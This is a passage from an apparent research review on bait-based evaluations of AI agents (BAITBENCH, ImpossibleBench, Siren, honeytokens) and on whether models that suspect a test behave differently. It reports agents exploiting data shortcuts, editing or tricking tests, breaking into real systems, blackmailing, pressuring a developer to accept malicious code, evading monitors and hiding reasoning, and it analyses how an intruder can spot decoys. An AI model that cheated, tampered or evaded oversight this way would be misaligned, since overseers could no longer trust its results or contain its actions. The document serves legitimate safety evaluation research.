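The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Bets On AI Agents* reports that two models completed about 9% fewer tasks with the combined measures in place. If the count comes from Siren's own scenarios, some loss is unavoidable, because those scenarios include tasks that are impossible for an agent that stays within bounds. On an ordinary test of skill, a 9% drop would be large enough to change model rankings.

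### Using bait to stop an agent

*Containing AI agents with honeytokens*, which Anthropic's Frontier Red Team published on December 3, 2026, combines honeytokens with inference hooks to detect and stop agents that exceed their scope or escape their sandboxes. Inference hooks are points where other software can step in while a model generates its output.

Only some of this applies to grader tampering. A false password on the host machine can catch an agent that has left the sandbox, but an agent that rewrites a test file inside the sandbox would never touch it, because it needs no password. Bait for agents that exceed their scope is more relevant, because a false login for the scoring server would work in much the same way. Evaluators would still have to measure that login's detection rate with seeded attempts on the grader, since a rate measured on sandbox escapes would be a poor guide.

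A sensitive alarm is also more disruptive when it stops runs automatically. If a harness had stopped the recent Claude models whenever they reached outside, it would have ended 21–32% of Siren's runs to prevent misuse in at most 1.6%. The evaluator would not have learned what the agents would have done next.

### BAITBENCH: a shortcut in the data

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) puts the bait, a shortcut, in the data that the agent has to analyse. The agent receives a training set and a public test set, then writes a program that makes predictions and tries to get the best public score within a time limit. A hidden test set lacks the shortcut.

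In the entity-overlap task, many rows come from the same source, such as one user or one device. The number to predict for a row from source *e* is:

target = β·*x* + *b*ₑ + noise

Here *x* stands for the row's 50 measured features, β·*x* is the part of the target that a model can learn from them, and *b*ₑ is the source's own offset, which does not depend on the features. The same sources appear in the training set and the public test set, so an agent can get a source's offset from its average target in the training data. The hidden set contains only new sources, whose offsets nobody can know.

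Suppose the offsets have a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2. An honest program can't predict the offset, so its typical error is √(1² + 0.2²), or about 1.02, on both test sets. A program that looks up averages gets an error close to 0.2 on the public set but at least 1.02 on the hidden one. The gap between the two scores is therefore almost zero for the honest program and 0.8 or more for the one that looks up averages. In the real experiment, the median gap was 1.005 for runs that the judges labelled as cheating and 0.012 for the others.

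The near-duplicate task is similar, except that the public rows have close copies in the training set and no label shows which rows belong together. In the third task, a coin flip decides each label, so a legitimate method can be right more than half the time only by luck. The proper response is to report that there is nothing to learn.

Seven agents each did 180 runs, covering three tasks, three sizes of dataset and two versions of the instructions. Two AI judges, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, read the evidence from each run, including both scores, and agreed in 93.6% of cases. They classed 57.1% of runs as cheating:

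| Model | Standard instructions | With a rule against such shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

Kimi's low rate is misleading because it recorded no experiments in 99 of its 178 judged runs. In the other 79, its rate was 46.8%.

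The overall figure depends heavily on which tasks are included. The judges found cheating in 82.5% of entity-overlap runs, 72.5% of near-duplicate runs and 16.3% of coin-flip runs. Without the coin-flip task, the average would be 77.5%.

The 57.1% also covers different kinds of conduct. The standard instructions forbade using the public test labels except through the scoring program, but not looking up averages in the training data, which data scientists routinely do when they expect the same customers to come back. Some common methods, such as predicting from the most similar known rows, will also exploit near-duplicates even if nobody intends it. On the coin-flip task, agents often read the forbidden labels and used them to choose between models. Judges were told not to count this by itself as cheating if the submitted program didn't depend on the leak and scored near chance on the hidden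 set.

Luck can open a gap too. With 100 rows, the public test set has only 20. A model that guesses at random has about a 6% chance of getting at least 14 of them right, so an agent that tries 50 unrelated models has a 95% chance of finding one that scores 70% or better. Keeping the best model is exactly what the instructions told agents to do. Cheating fell from 70.7% of runs with 100 rows to 47.9% with 100,000. Prasad and colleagues suggest that larger datasets make the honest signal easier to fit, but some of the fall may simply be due to fewer lucky scores. (The fall did not occur on the entity-overlap task.)

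Cheating is more incriminating in the runs with the added rule, because the rule warned agents against leakage, duplicates and overlapping sources, which covers the planted shortcuts. The average cheating rate still fell by only 6.2 points, to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24.4 points, while DeepSeek's rose. Asking agents to assess the validity of every experiment as they logged it did not reduce cheating, which occurred in 40 of 71 runs with this request and 35 of 63 without it.

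Another AI judge reviewed the runs that both original judges had labelled as cheating. For six of the seven agents, it judged that the agent was aware of the shortcut in at least 88% of these runs. But an agent can notice a pattern in the data without knowing that it's illegitimate. DeepSeek presented the shortcut as a successful strategy in 77.9% of its cheating runs and questioned it in 1.1%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned it in 34.7% of its cheating runs but still submitted it.

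### ImpossibleBench: tests that contradict the task

BAITBENCH needs judges to decide what counts as cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025), the Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic study that CAISI cited, mostly avoids that difficulty by making honest success impossible. It changes the tests in existing programming tasks so that they contradict the written specification. In the "one-off" version, one test requires a wrong value, such as 3 where the specification implies 2. In the "conflicting" version, two tests require different results for the same input. The instructions tell the agent to follow the specification, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if the tests are faulty. Because an agent that follows these instructions will fail the tests, the pass rate measures how often agents cheat.

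The benchmark has 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 from LiveCodeBench, a collection of shorter algorithm problems. Each task comes in both versions. Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the official repair nor an empty submission could pass the altered SWE-bench tests. They could not run the same check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions, so a few of its tasks may be solvable.

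GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks, 54% of the conflicting ones, and only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The SWE-bench rates probably differ because an agent can pass a one-off test just by writing code that returns the wrong value, and it may treat the test as evidence of what users really want. Claude Opus 4.1 defended one such change as "backward compatibility", and an AI monitor accepted the excuse. Conflicting tests usually require an outright trick. GPT-5 wrote an object that was equal to any piece of text, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrote a function that counted its calls so it could return a different answer the second time.

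These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their rates are mostly history. The experiments on what changes the rate are still useful:

| Change | Tasks (conflicting version) | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
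| Option to ask for a human and end the run | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to ask for a human and end the run | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

The strict prompt already told agents to stop if the tests were faulty, but they couldn't, because the harness returned the test results after each failed submission and made them continue. When given an option to end the run, GPT-5 and o3 mostly used it. The option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

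Whether a monitor catches the cheating also depends on how the model cheats. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79% of their cheating by editing the tests, which a hash check would catch. OpenAI's models used a wider mix of methods, including some that leave the test files untouched, such as writing special cases for the tests or creating objects that return false results when compared. AI monitors that read the transcripts caught 86–89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42–65% on SWE-bench.

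Zhong and colleagues found that models cheated more on impossible versions of easy SWE-bench tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The harder tasks may have been harder to cheat on, because cheating in a large program still requires the agent to understand the code.

### Results for newer models

Gray Swan, an AI security company, has published a benchmark of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives a rate of 0.8% across 25 scenarios for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model tested, and 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports much higher rates for two other recent models, 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7.

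Small differences between low scores mean little. A model that cheated every time in one of the 25 scenarios and never in the others would score 4%. A single scenario could therefore account for the whole gap between GPT-6.2 Astra and the Claude models, but not for a gap of nearly 50 points.

### Why the rates are hard to compare

| Experiment | What the agent had to do to count | Honest route to success | Models | Rate |
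|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siren | Look outside the sandbox or try to | In some scenarios, none | Four recent Claude models | 21–32% |
| Siren | Misuse the bait beyond any reasonable reading | In some scenarios, none | Four recent Claude models | 0.6–1.6% |
| BAITBENCH | Submit a program that benefits from the shortcut | On two of three tasks | Seven models from before mid-2026 | 57.1% |
| ImpossibleBench (SWE-bench tasks) | Pass tests that contradict the specification | None | GPT-5 | 54–76% |

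BAITBENCH counts programs that break no stated rule, while Siren's misuse measure excludes anything a reasonable reader could excuse. The table therefore doesn't show that cheating fell from most runs to about one in a hundred. The results within Siren are much better evidence of improvement, because misuse on the same measure fell from 25.8% for Mythos 5 to 1.6% or less for the recent models.

Changing the definition can change how two models compare. If BAITBENCH counted only runs in which the agent questioned the shortcut and then submitted it, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate would fall from 69% to about 24%, and DeepSeek's from 55% to about 0.6%. DeepSeek's rate would be so low mainly because it rarely expressed a doubt, and any measure that depends on what agents admit will favour those that say less.

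Prasad and colleagues built tasks in which the shortcut was easy to find and took little effort. A shortcut that takes more work, or that the instructions more obviously rule out, could well attract fewer agents, so they go too far in describing their result as a lower bound on how often agents pursue inflated scores when they can.

### Does bait create the behaviour it measures?

Bait may cause some of the misconduct it is meant to detect, and the experiments give this objection some support. Siren includes jobs that agents can't finish honestly and texts that urge them to search thoroughly, and ImpossibleBench consists entirely of impossible tasks. BAITBENCH's instructions contain a sample log with the entry "try target mean by group", which is nearly the entity-overlap shortcut. The sample marks that attempt as discarded but still presents it as a normal thing to try.

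The wording of the instructions can change the rate. A change in wording cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1% on one set of impossible tasks, and Siren's rules nearly stopped the recent Claude models from reaching outside. A bait rate therefore describes a model under particular instructions, and an evaluator who quotes the rate should quote the instructions too.

But pressure doesn't always make agents cheat. In pilot runs on a different research task, Prasad and colleagues told agents that strong results were essential for a funding demonstration, cut their computing budget and set unreachable targets, but saw no clear cheating. Agents on that task could always make another small legitimate change, which may be why they didn't look for a shortcut.

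Removing prohibitions had more effect in another pilot, in which Claude agents trained small language models. When Prasad and colleagues deleted four rules, including one against training on the test data, the agents cheated in four of five runs, compared with none of the four runs under the original rules. The runs differed in length and in the model being trained, so the comparison is only suggestive. Such results are fragile. In another pilot, asking agents to log their experiments seemed to eliminate cheating in three runs, but every BAITBENCH run included a logging instruction and most of the agents still cheated.

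Evaluators can test the objection directly by running the same scenarios with and without the tempting text. If agents take the bait in 30% of runs with the text and 24% without it, the text accounts for six points and the other 24 need another explanation. Evaluators would need about 850 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small. They could also run a version with an honest way to finish the task, to measure how much of the rate comes from impossible tasks.

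Defenders of bait can reply that real evaluations contain openings and pressure that nobody planned. The share of runs with tampering is the product of two factors:

P(tampering) = P(opening) × P(agent takes it | opening)

Bait guarantees that an agent has an opportunity to tamper, so evaluators can measure how often agents take it. This makes the measured rate a poor estimate of how often agents tamper in practice, and Anthropic doesn't present Siren's rates as one. The rate is still useful to anyone who can't rule out holes in a sandbox.

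Anthropic's incidents show how far the rate of harmful actions across all runs can differ from the rate when a model has an opening. Anthropic traced the three break-ins it first reported to six of the 141,006 runs it had reviewed, or about one in 23,500, but most of those runs may never have offered such an opening. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that when Anthropic recreated the situations behind the break-ins, the rate of severely harmful actions was 82%, and still roughly 31–33% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic chose these situations because models had already gone wrong in them, so they are not a fair sample of openings. But the original openings came from the configuration error described earlier, not from planted bait.

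Mythos 5.1 misused Siren's bait in 12.7% of scenarios, well below its rate in the recreated incidents. The two rates were measured differently and aren't strictly comparable, but there is no sign in them that Siren's artificial temptations exaggerate what the model would do in a bad real situation. The models in the incidents were under unusual pressure because they had been told to hack something, so Anthropic considers the same behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, though many evaluations of hacking skill give such instructions.

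Siren's rules might have prevented some of these break-ins, but they come with an accurate description of the sandbox. In most of its hacking evaluations, Anthropic tells the model that the environment has no internet connection, but in these runs there was one.

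## Whether models that suspect a test avoid the bait

A model that leaves bait alone may have no inclination to tamper, or it may suspect that somebody is watching. If it held back only because of that suspicion, it could behave worse when it believes the work is real. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition or suspicion that it is being tested. Its effect on bait-taking is hard to predict, because suspicion seems to make models more careful in some experiments and less careful in others.

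### Recognition, suspicion and restraint

Suppose an agent comes across a decoy answer key. It may recognise that the run is a test, write this in its reasoning, recognise that the file is a plant, and leave the file alone for that reason. These are separate events. An agent on a programming benchmark may be sure that it is in a test and still take the answer key for something the benchmark's makers forgot to delete. It may also spot the plant and open it anyway. Each event needs its own evidence:

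| What the model does | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|
| Recognises a test | It tells test runs from real ones better than chance |
| Says so | A remark in its reasoning or output |
| Recognises the bait | It picks out the planted object from similar genuine ones |
| Acts differently because of it | Its behaviour changes when evaluators change only what it believes |

Remarks about being tested are the easiest evidence to collect, but they show recognition only if the model makes them less often in real use. A model that began every job with "this may be a test" would score 100% on the usual measure even if it couldn't tell tests from real use. Two OpenAI researchers, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, compared tests with real use in November 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). They gave six models a test of whether agents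 respect warnings, and compared the runs with similar situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the models mentioned a test in their reasoning in 57.0–83.7% of the test runs and 4.6–23.5% of the real ones. This suggests that the models can tell the two apart to some extent, though they also sometimes suspect a test in real use.

AISI describes a more direct check. It built simulated coding jobs inside an imaginary AI company and tested whether models could tell records of these jobs from records of AISI staff working with Claude Code.

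A model's failure to mention a test is also weak evidence that it didn't suspect one. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, AISI's December report on how well monitors can catch misbehaving agents, found that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than expected. One such property is models' need to write out their reasoning on hard problems. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving a given subject out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggle to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

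AISI's results show that a recent model could probably recognise a simple trap and decide what to do about it without mentioning it in writing. But AISI tested such omissions only under explicit instructions, so its results don't show that models hide their suspicions unprompted. Being watched may also change how much a model writes. OpenAI found that its agents wrote much less reasoning when told that a monitor was reading it, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote in one run that the evaluator was reading its thoughts.

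Some models now remark so often that they may be in a test that the remarks hardly distinguish one run from another. In a test before its release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs. That left only 4% of runs for comparison, so an evaluator can learn very little about whether the model behaved worse when it suspected nothing.

### Evidence that suspicion restrains models

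In Siren, the models that voiced suspicion more often also misused the bait less. Clubic reports that the four recent models mentioned a possible test in 43–67% of scenarios, with Sonnet 5.5 highest, while the two older models did so in 29% and 36%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani could not tell whether suspicion made the recent models more careful or whether both traits came from training.

The published rates limit how much *voiced* suspicion can explain the differences in misuse between models. Suppose a model never misuses the bait once it has voiced suspicion. Mythos 5 misused the bait in 25.8% of scenarios, and these would all have to be among the 64–71% in which it voiced no suspicion, giving a misuse rate of 36–40% in those scenarios. Sonnet 5.5 voiced no suspicion in 33% of scenarios, so at the same rate it would have misused the bait in 12–13% of all scenarios, but no recent model exceeded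 1.6%.

Most of the fall must therefore have another cause, which could be training or suspicion that the models did not express. The calculation assumes that suspicion is no more common in the scenarios where the model would otherwise have misused the bait than in the others. If suspicion is more common there, it could explain more of the fall.

In 2025, researchers could still compare runs in which a model believed its situation was real with runs in which it believed it was being tested. In Anthropic's study of agentic misalignment that year, Claude Opus 4 could blackmail someone, and did so in 55.1% of the runs in which it had stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it had called the situation a test. The difference may not be due to suspicion alone, because the model formed its own opinion in each run, and whatever made some runs look artificial may also have made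 blackmail look less useful.

Students on a Harvard course applied the same comparison to tampering. Their agents had to write a sorting program within a time limit, which was impossible to meet in half of the runs, and could edit the tests. When asked to consider whether the situation was real, Claude Opus 4 called it a test in 29 of 36 runs and tampered in none of them. It called the other 7 real and tampered in one, by raising a time limit it thought was a mistake. That single case means very little, since one placed at random among the 36 runs would fall in those 7 about 19% of the time. In an earlier round with more dramatic prompts, the same model voiced suspicion without being asked in 8 of 24 runs. It tampered in 5 of those 8 and in 5 of the other 16, so it tampered more often when it voiced suspicion, but these runs are also too few to mean much.

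Experiments that change whether a model believes it is being tested give better evidence. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, edited models' written reasoning. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure* reports that covert actions (such as lying or secretly breaking rules) became more common when remarks about a test were removed and rarer when they were added. The study has the same ambiguity as Siren, because training against covert actions cut their rate in o3 from 13.0% to 0.4% but also made the model's remarks about tests more explicit. Part of the improvement may therefore have occurred only in tests.

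Anthropic instead changed a model's internal activity. When a model processes text, this activity forms patterns that researchers can sometimes link to a concept, and "steering" means strengthening or weakening such a pattern while the model runs. In 2025 Anthropic weakened patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 linked to recognising a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often in some of the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer a current model, but together with the edited reasoning, this result is good evidence that suspecting a test can make a model misbehave less.

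*AutoHoney*, a system that generates honeypots automatically, extends the finding to bait in real software. It placed opportunities for sabotage in four production codebases and tested models that had been given a conflicting goal, for example through the system prompt or planted documentation. Recognising the test usually made models less likely to take the bait, but some took it anyway. Even a trivial goal, promoting mechanical pencils, produced substantial scheming, while urgency had little effect. Because the goals were planted, the experiment shows how suspicion affects models that already have a reason to misbehave. It provides weaker evidence about models with no goal beyond finishing their task.

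### Evidence that models take the bait anyway

In contrast, *Hacking the Hackers*, a white paper from the security vendor Horizon3.ai, reports that when a model's reasoning had identified a trap, the model still attacked it 73.4% of the time and avoided it 20% of the time. In the experiment, 21 models played attackers and answered 174 written questions about what to attack in material such as file listings and web traffic. Overall, they fell for 78.5% of the traps, compared with 37% for 47 human testers in an earlier study.

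Models that recognised more traps were hardly any better at avoiding them. Claude Opus 4.8 recognised traps in 98% of its reasoning and fell for 73% of them, while Llama 4 Maverick recognised 10% and fell for 68%. Across the 21 models, the rank correlation between recognising traps and falling for them was 0.08, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.5.

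The set-up probably explains much of the result. The models' task was to attack, and they faced no penalty for marking a line that turned out to be bait, so it made sense to probe even when they suspected a trap. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, described one suspicious server version as "possibly a honeypot banner, but worth probing". The result may not apply to an agent that has an honest task and rules against leaving it.

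An agent that recognises one piece of bait may still trust another. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026) examined reports from 110 runs in which ARTEX, an AI agent that attacks websites, worked among planted decoys. In 10 runs the report called something a decoy or trap, and in 5 of these it still presented a planted value as genuine. In one, ARTEX concluded that a leaked administrator password was a decoy because the login failed, then reported a planted secret key from the same file as real. This is mildly good news for evaluators who worry that a suspicious agent will avoid all their traps. But ARTEX was looking for things to report, so it had little reason to hold back.

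Suspecting a test can even make a model less restrained. According to the Russian report *Anthropic создала ловушку для ИИ-моделей и проверила, будут ли те нарушать запреты* (2026), O'Rahilly said that other Anthropic experiments had unexpectedly suggested that Claude may respect limits better when it believes a situation is real. The break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests fit this pattern. According to Anthropic's account, quoted in *claude also hacked external companies during cyber evals*, the models were mostly wrong about whether their surroundings were real. Where a model recognised that a system was real and carried on, it assumed that the system was part of the challenge.

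In a similar incident at AISI in July 2026, a Mythos 5 agent created fake accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and pressed a real developer to accept malicious code. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent had reasoned that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", but it seems to have decided that the developers were part of the exercise. A yes-or-no question about whether the agent suspected a test would not capture both beliefs.

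OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use may explain why suspicion can make models either more or less likely to succeed. All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. Success varied widely with what the model thought the test was for. Models succeeded in 61.3% of attempts where they correctly guessed that the aim was to respect warnings, but in only 22.8% of those where they guessed that it was to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material. An agent on guard against hidden instructions has a reason to ignore a warning in a tool's output. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases with real ones only approximately and that six models are a small sample. The guesses also weren't assigned at random, so wrong guesses may have been more common in harder cases.

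An agent can misread a planted password in a similar way. If it thinks the evaluator is testing its honesty, it will probably leave the password alone, but if it thinks the evaluator is testing its hacking skill, it may assume it is supposed to use the password. Evaluators should therefore record both whether the agent suspects a test and what it thinks the test measures.

### When an intruder can check the bait

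Even if suspicious agents trigger fewer alarms, they may not be attacking less. Gans showed why in a model published in September 2026, in which an intruder can check whether a key is a decoy before using it. The idea is clear from a simple case. An intruder finds a key that is a decoy with probability *q*. Using a real key gains the intruder *G*, and using a decoy costs *L*. Without a check, using the key is worth, on average:

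(1 − *q*)*G* − *qL*

The intruder's expected gain from using a key is zero when the share of keys that are decoys, *q*, equals *G*/(*G* + *L*), where *G* is the gain from a real key and *L* is the loss from getting caught. If *G* is 10 and *L* is 40, the intruder is indifferent at 10/50, or 20%. The intruder uses every key if decoys are rarer than that, accepting the occasional alarm, and stays away if they are more common.

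Now suppose the intruder gets a free and perfect check. If decoys are rare, the check saves the losses from decoys, which average *qL*. If decoys are common, it makes an attack worthwhile that the intruder would otherwise have given up, and the average gain is (1 − *q*)*G*. The check is worth whichever of these is smaller. They are equal at the point of indifference, where the check is worth the most:

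*GL*/(*G* + *L*) = (10 × 40)/50 = 8

A defender who plants just enough decoys to make intruders hesitate therefore also gives them the strongest reason to learn to recognise decoys. The table shows what happens with fewer or more decoys than that, for 100 keys that the intruder finds one at a time. The defender sees only the second-to-last column.

| Decoys among the keys | Intruder's check | Alarms | Real keys used |
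|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | None | 10 | 90 |
| 10% | Perfect | 0 | 90 |
| 30% | None | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | Perfect | 0 | 70 |
| 30% | Misses one decoy in five | 6 | 70 |

With 10% decoys, a perfect check removes every alarm and prevents no attacks. With 30%, a perfect check raises the number of real keys used from none to 70, while alarms stay at zero. An unreliable check produces a few alarms where there had been none, because the intruder is now willing to attack, and a defender who wants to catch intruders might welcome this. *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* (2017) describes a related result from an older honeypot model, in which being able to detect honeypots always helps the attacker but sometimes helps the defender too.

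In AISI's December report, some attacks succeeded without setting off an alarm, although the alarms came from a monitor that read the agents' actions, not from bait. In the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

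A tested model differs from Gans's intruder in several ways. The intruder wants to get in and weighs only gains and losses. A model may leave a key unused even after identifying it as real, because its instructions forbid using it. In that case, getting better at recognizing decoys would not change its behavior. A model may also lose nothing when an alarm goes off. If *L* is zero, the point of indifference rises to 100%, and it makes sense to try anything with any chance of being real. Horizon3's models did something close to this.

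Gans's intruder also becomes more cautious as decoys become more likely, whereas some of the models in the security incidents became less cautious because they thought nothing around them was real. If an evaluator closes every real route before planting bait, there are no real keys left to use, so the absence of an alert can't mean that a model attacked successfully with one. The warning applies in full only where some real routes remain open, perhaps without the evaluator's knowledge.

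### More realistic settings

The obvious response to suspicion is to make tests look more like real work. According to OpenAI, its more capable models can recognize tests by inconsistent tool replies, made-up data, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular reaction. False credentials have similar weaknesses. *PHANTOM* (2026), which describes a honeytoken generator, gives the example of a cloud key with a valid format but a generic user name and the most common server region. In a real payments company, the names attached to a key would match the company's services.

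Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic now bases some test scenarios on transcripts of real internal work and supports them with realistic infrastructure. AISI also makes its simulated coding jobs more realistic by adding imitations of an AI company's internal systems to Petri, Anthropic's open-source testing framework. With these additions, models consider the possibility of a test much less often than with Petri alone.

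These improvements may not last. OpenAI warns that a setting which convinces one generation of models may look artificial to the next, even if it came from real conversations, because the simulated tool replies can still be inconsistent. An agent can also suspect a test because of its surroundings, however convincing the planted password is. OpenClaw, for example, worked out that it was running at a testing institute while in AISI's sandbox.

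If a model voices less suspicion after evaluators try to make a setting more realistic, it may believe the new setting, or it may have stopped writing down its doubts. Evaluators can partly tell these explanations apart by asking a fresh copy of the model to sort records of test runs from records of real runs. If the copy still sorts them well, the setting hasn't become realistic.

Very convincing tests have a drawback. If models often encounter detailed imitations of real companies, realistic detail is no longer much evidence that harm would be real. The Mythos 5 agent in AISI's incident had good evidence that GitHub was real and still treated the people there as fictional characters. Clear rules about which systems an agent may touch help because they apply whether or not the agent believes its surroundings are real.

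### Paired runs that differ only in the cues

To find out whether suspicion changes behaviour, evaluators can run each scenario in two versions, one of which looks more artificial. One version might have a believable project history and the other obvious placeholder names. Both have the same task, rules and bait, and the bait takes the same effort to reach. Because evaluators choose which version each run gets, a difference in bait-taking can't come from the model being more suspicious in easier or harder runs.

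Suppose the artificial cues raise the share of runs with suspicion from 30% to 70%, and the model takes the bait in 8% of these runs instead of 12%. The cues have lowered bait-taking by 4 percentage points, but only 40% of runs changed from unsuspecting to suspicious. If the cues affect behaviour only through suspicion and never reduce it, the effect in the runs that changed is:

(8% − 12%) / (70% − 30%) = −10 percentage points

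Suspicion stopped the model from taking the bait in about one in ten of the runs where the cues determined whether it was suspicious. Comparing all suspicious runs with the rest would mix this effect with the effects of everything else that makes a model suspicious.

With this method, an evaluator would need nearly 900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the bait rate from 12% to 8%, and more if runs of the same scenario tend to have similar results. When bait rates are around 1%, as with the misuse rates of recent models in Siren, samples larger than this may still be inconclusive.

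It is also hard to change the cues that suggest a test without changing the temptation to tamper. When the Harvard students toned down their prompts, Claude Opus 4 stopped voicing suspicion, and its tampering fell from 10 of 24 runs to 1 of 36. But the new prompts also dropped phrases that encouraged the agent to be creative and consider every option, so it is unclear whether tampering fell because the model was less suspicious or because it had less encouragement.

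Unvoiced suspicion can also distort the calculation. If the cues raise the share of suspicious runs by 60 points but the models' remarks show a rise of only 40, the formula overstates the effect of suspicion by half. The 4-point difference in bait-taking is still sound, so evaluators should report it first and treat the estimated effect as a rough guide.

### Measurements inside the model

Reading a model's internal activity might reveal suspicion that it doesn't write down. In Anthropic's behavioural audits, an investigator examines each transcript with tools that interpret this activity, and an AI judge then rates the evidence of evaluation awareness from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the readings link awareness of a test to a definite choice by the model. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts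 reached this level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This measure is much stricter than counting remarks, and the 43% shouldn't be compared directly with the 96% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility of a test in AISI's study. But as cheema points out, a judge can find that awareness shaped a choice without finding whether it made the choice better or worse, or how often the model would have chosen differently, which is what an evaluator most wants to know. A model that suspects a trap and reports it to the evaluator could be counted the same way as one that suspects a trap and hides its tampering more carefully.

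cheema argues that the real goal should be "evaluation invariance", meaning that a model behaves the same way whether or not it believes it is in a test. By that standard, a high rate of awareness would be harmless if it made no difference to behaviour. The argument is a good one for traps, since nobody can promise to keep every future test convincing. But invariance is harder to demonstrate than awareness. It requires a comparison with runs in which the model believes the situation is real, and those are becoming scarce.

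Steering can create such runs artificially, as in the Sonnet 4.5 experiment. But one internal pattern rarely corresponds to exactly one belief. A pattern linked to tests may also contribute to general caution or to noticing that something is false, so weakening it could increase bait-taking without changing the model's beliefs about the test. Evaluators can partly check for this by weakening unrelated patterns to the same degree and by confirming that the steered model can still do its ordinary tasks. If weakening unrelated patterns increases bait-taking just as much, the experiment doesn't show whether suspicion had any effect.

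A model may suspect a test even when researchers detect no sign that it does. According to Business Standard, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that the company's methods for measuring evaluation awareness are imperfect and that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

### Private traps that change over time

Traps also become less effective over time. Papers, published code and leaked transcripts can end up in training data, and a later model may then recognise a file name or a whole scenario. Evaluators can publish how a type of trap works but keep the files, names and locations private and change them regularly.

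A simple formula in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) shows how much depends on keeping bait indistinguishable from the real thing. If an intruder sees *m* real credentials and *k* honeytokens and picks one at random, and the alarm misses a share β of uses, then:

P(detection) = *k*/(*m* + *k*) × (1 − β)

With one real credential, three honeytokens and an alarm that misses 5% of uses, the chance of detection is 0.75 × 0.95, or about 71%. But if anything about its function identifies the real credential, the chance can fall to almost zero, however many honeytokens there are. The method makes honeytokens look realistic by generating each one from a statistical model of which characters follow one another in credentials of that type, but the name of the tool that uses them can still reveal which credential is real.

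A general warning that traps may exist weakens them less than knowledge of the particular traps does. *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026) tested RedHerring, a defence that puts decoy vulnerabilities into software to waste AI attackers' time. An agent based on Qwen3.8-Flash that was warned of possible decoys still confirmed 37.2% fewer real vulnerabilities than an agent given the same warning but working on code without decoys. The warning reduced the effort the first agent spent on decoys, but they still took up about 30% of the text it generated.

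The warning also lowered the number of real vulnerabilities the agent found in code that contained no decoys, because an agent that distrusts everything rejects some genuine finds. This supports CAISI's decision to remove a notice about monitoring from its CVE-Bench prompt, and it suggests that evaluation awareness can lower scores even when the agent does not cheat. Golinelli and colleagues did not warn their agents about the decoys on the practice websites, and they expect that an instruction to distrust the environment would change their results.

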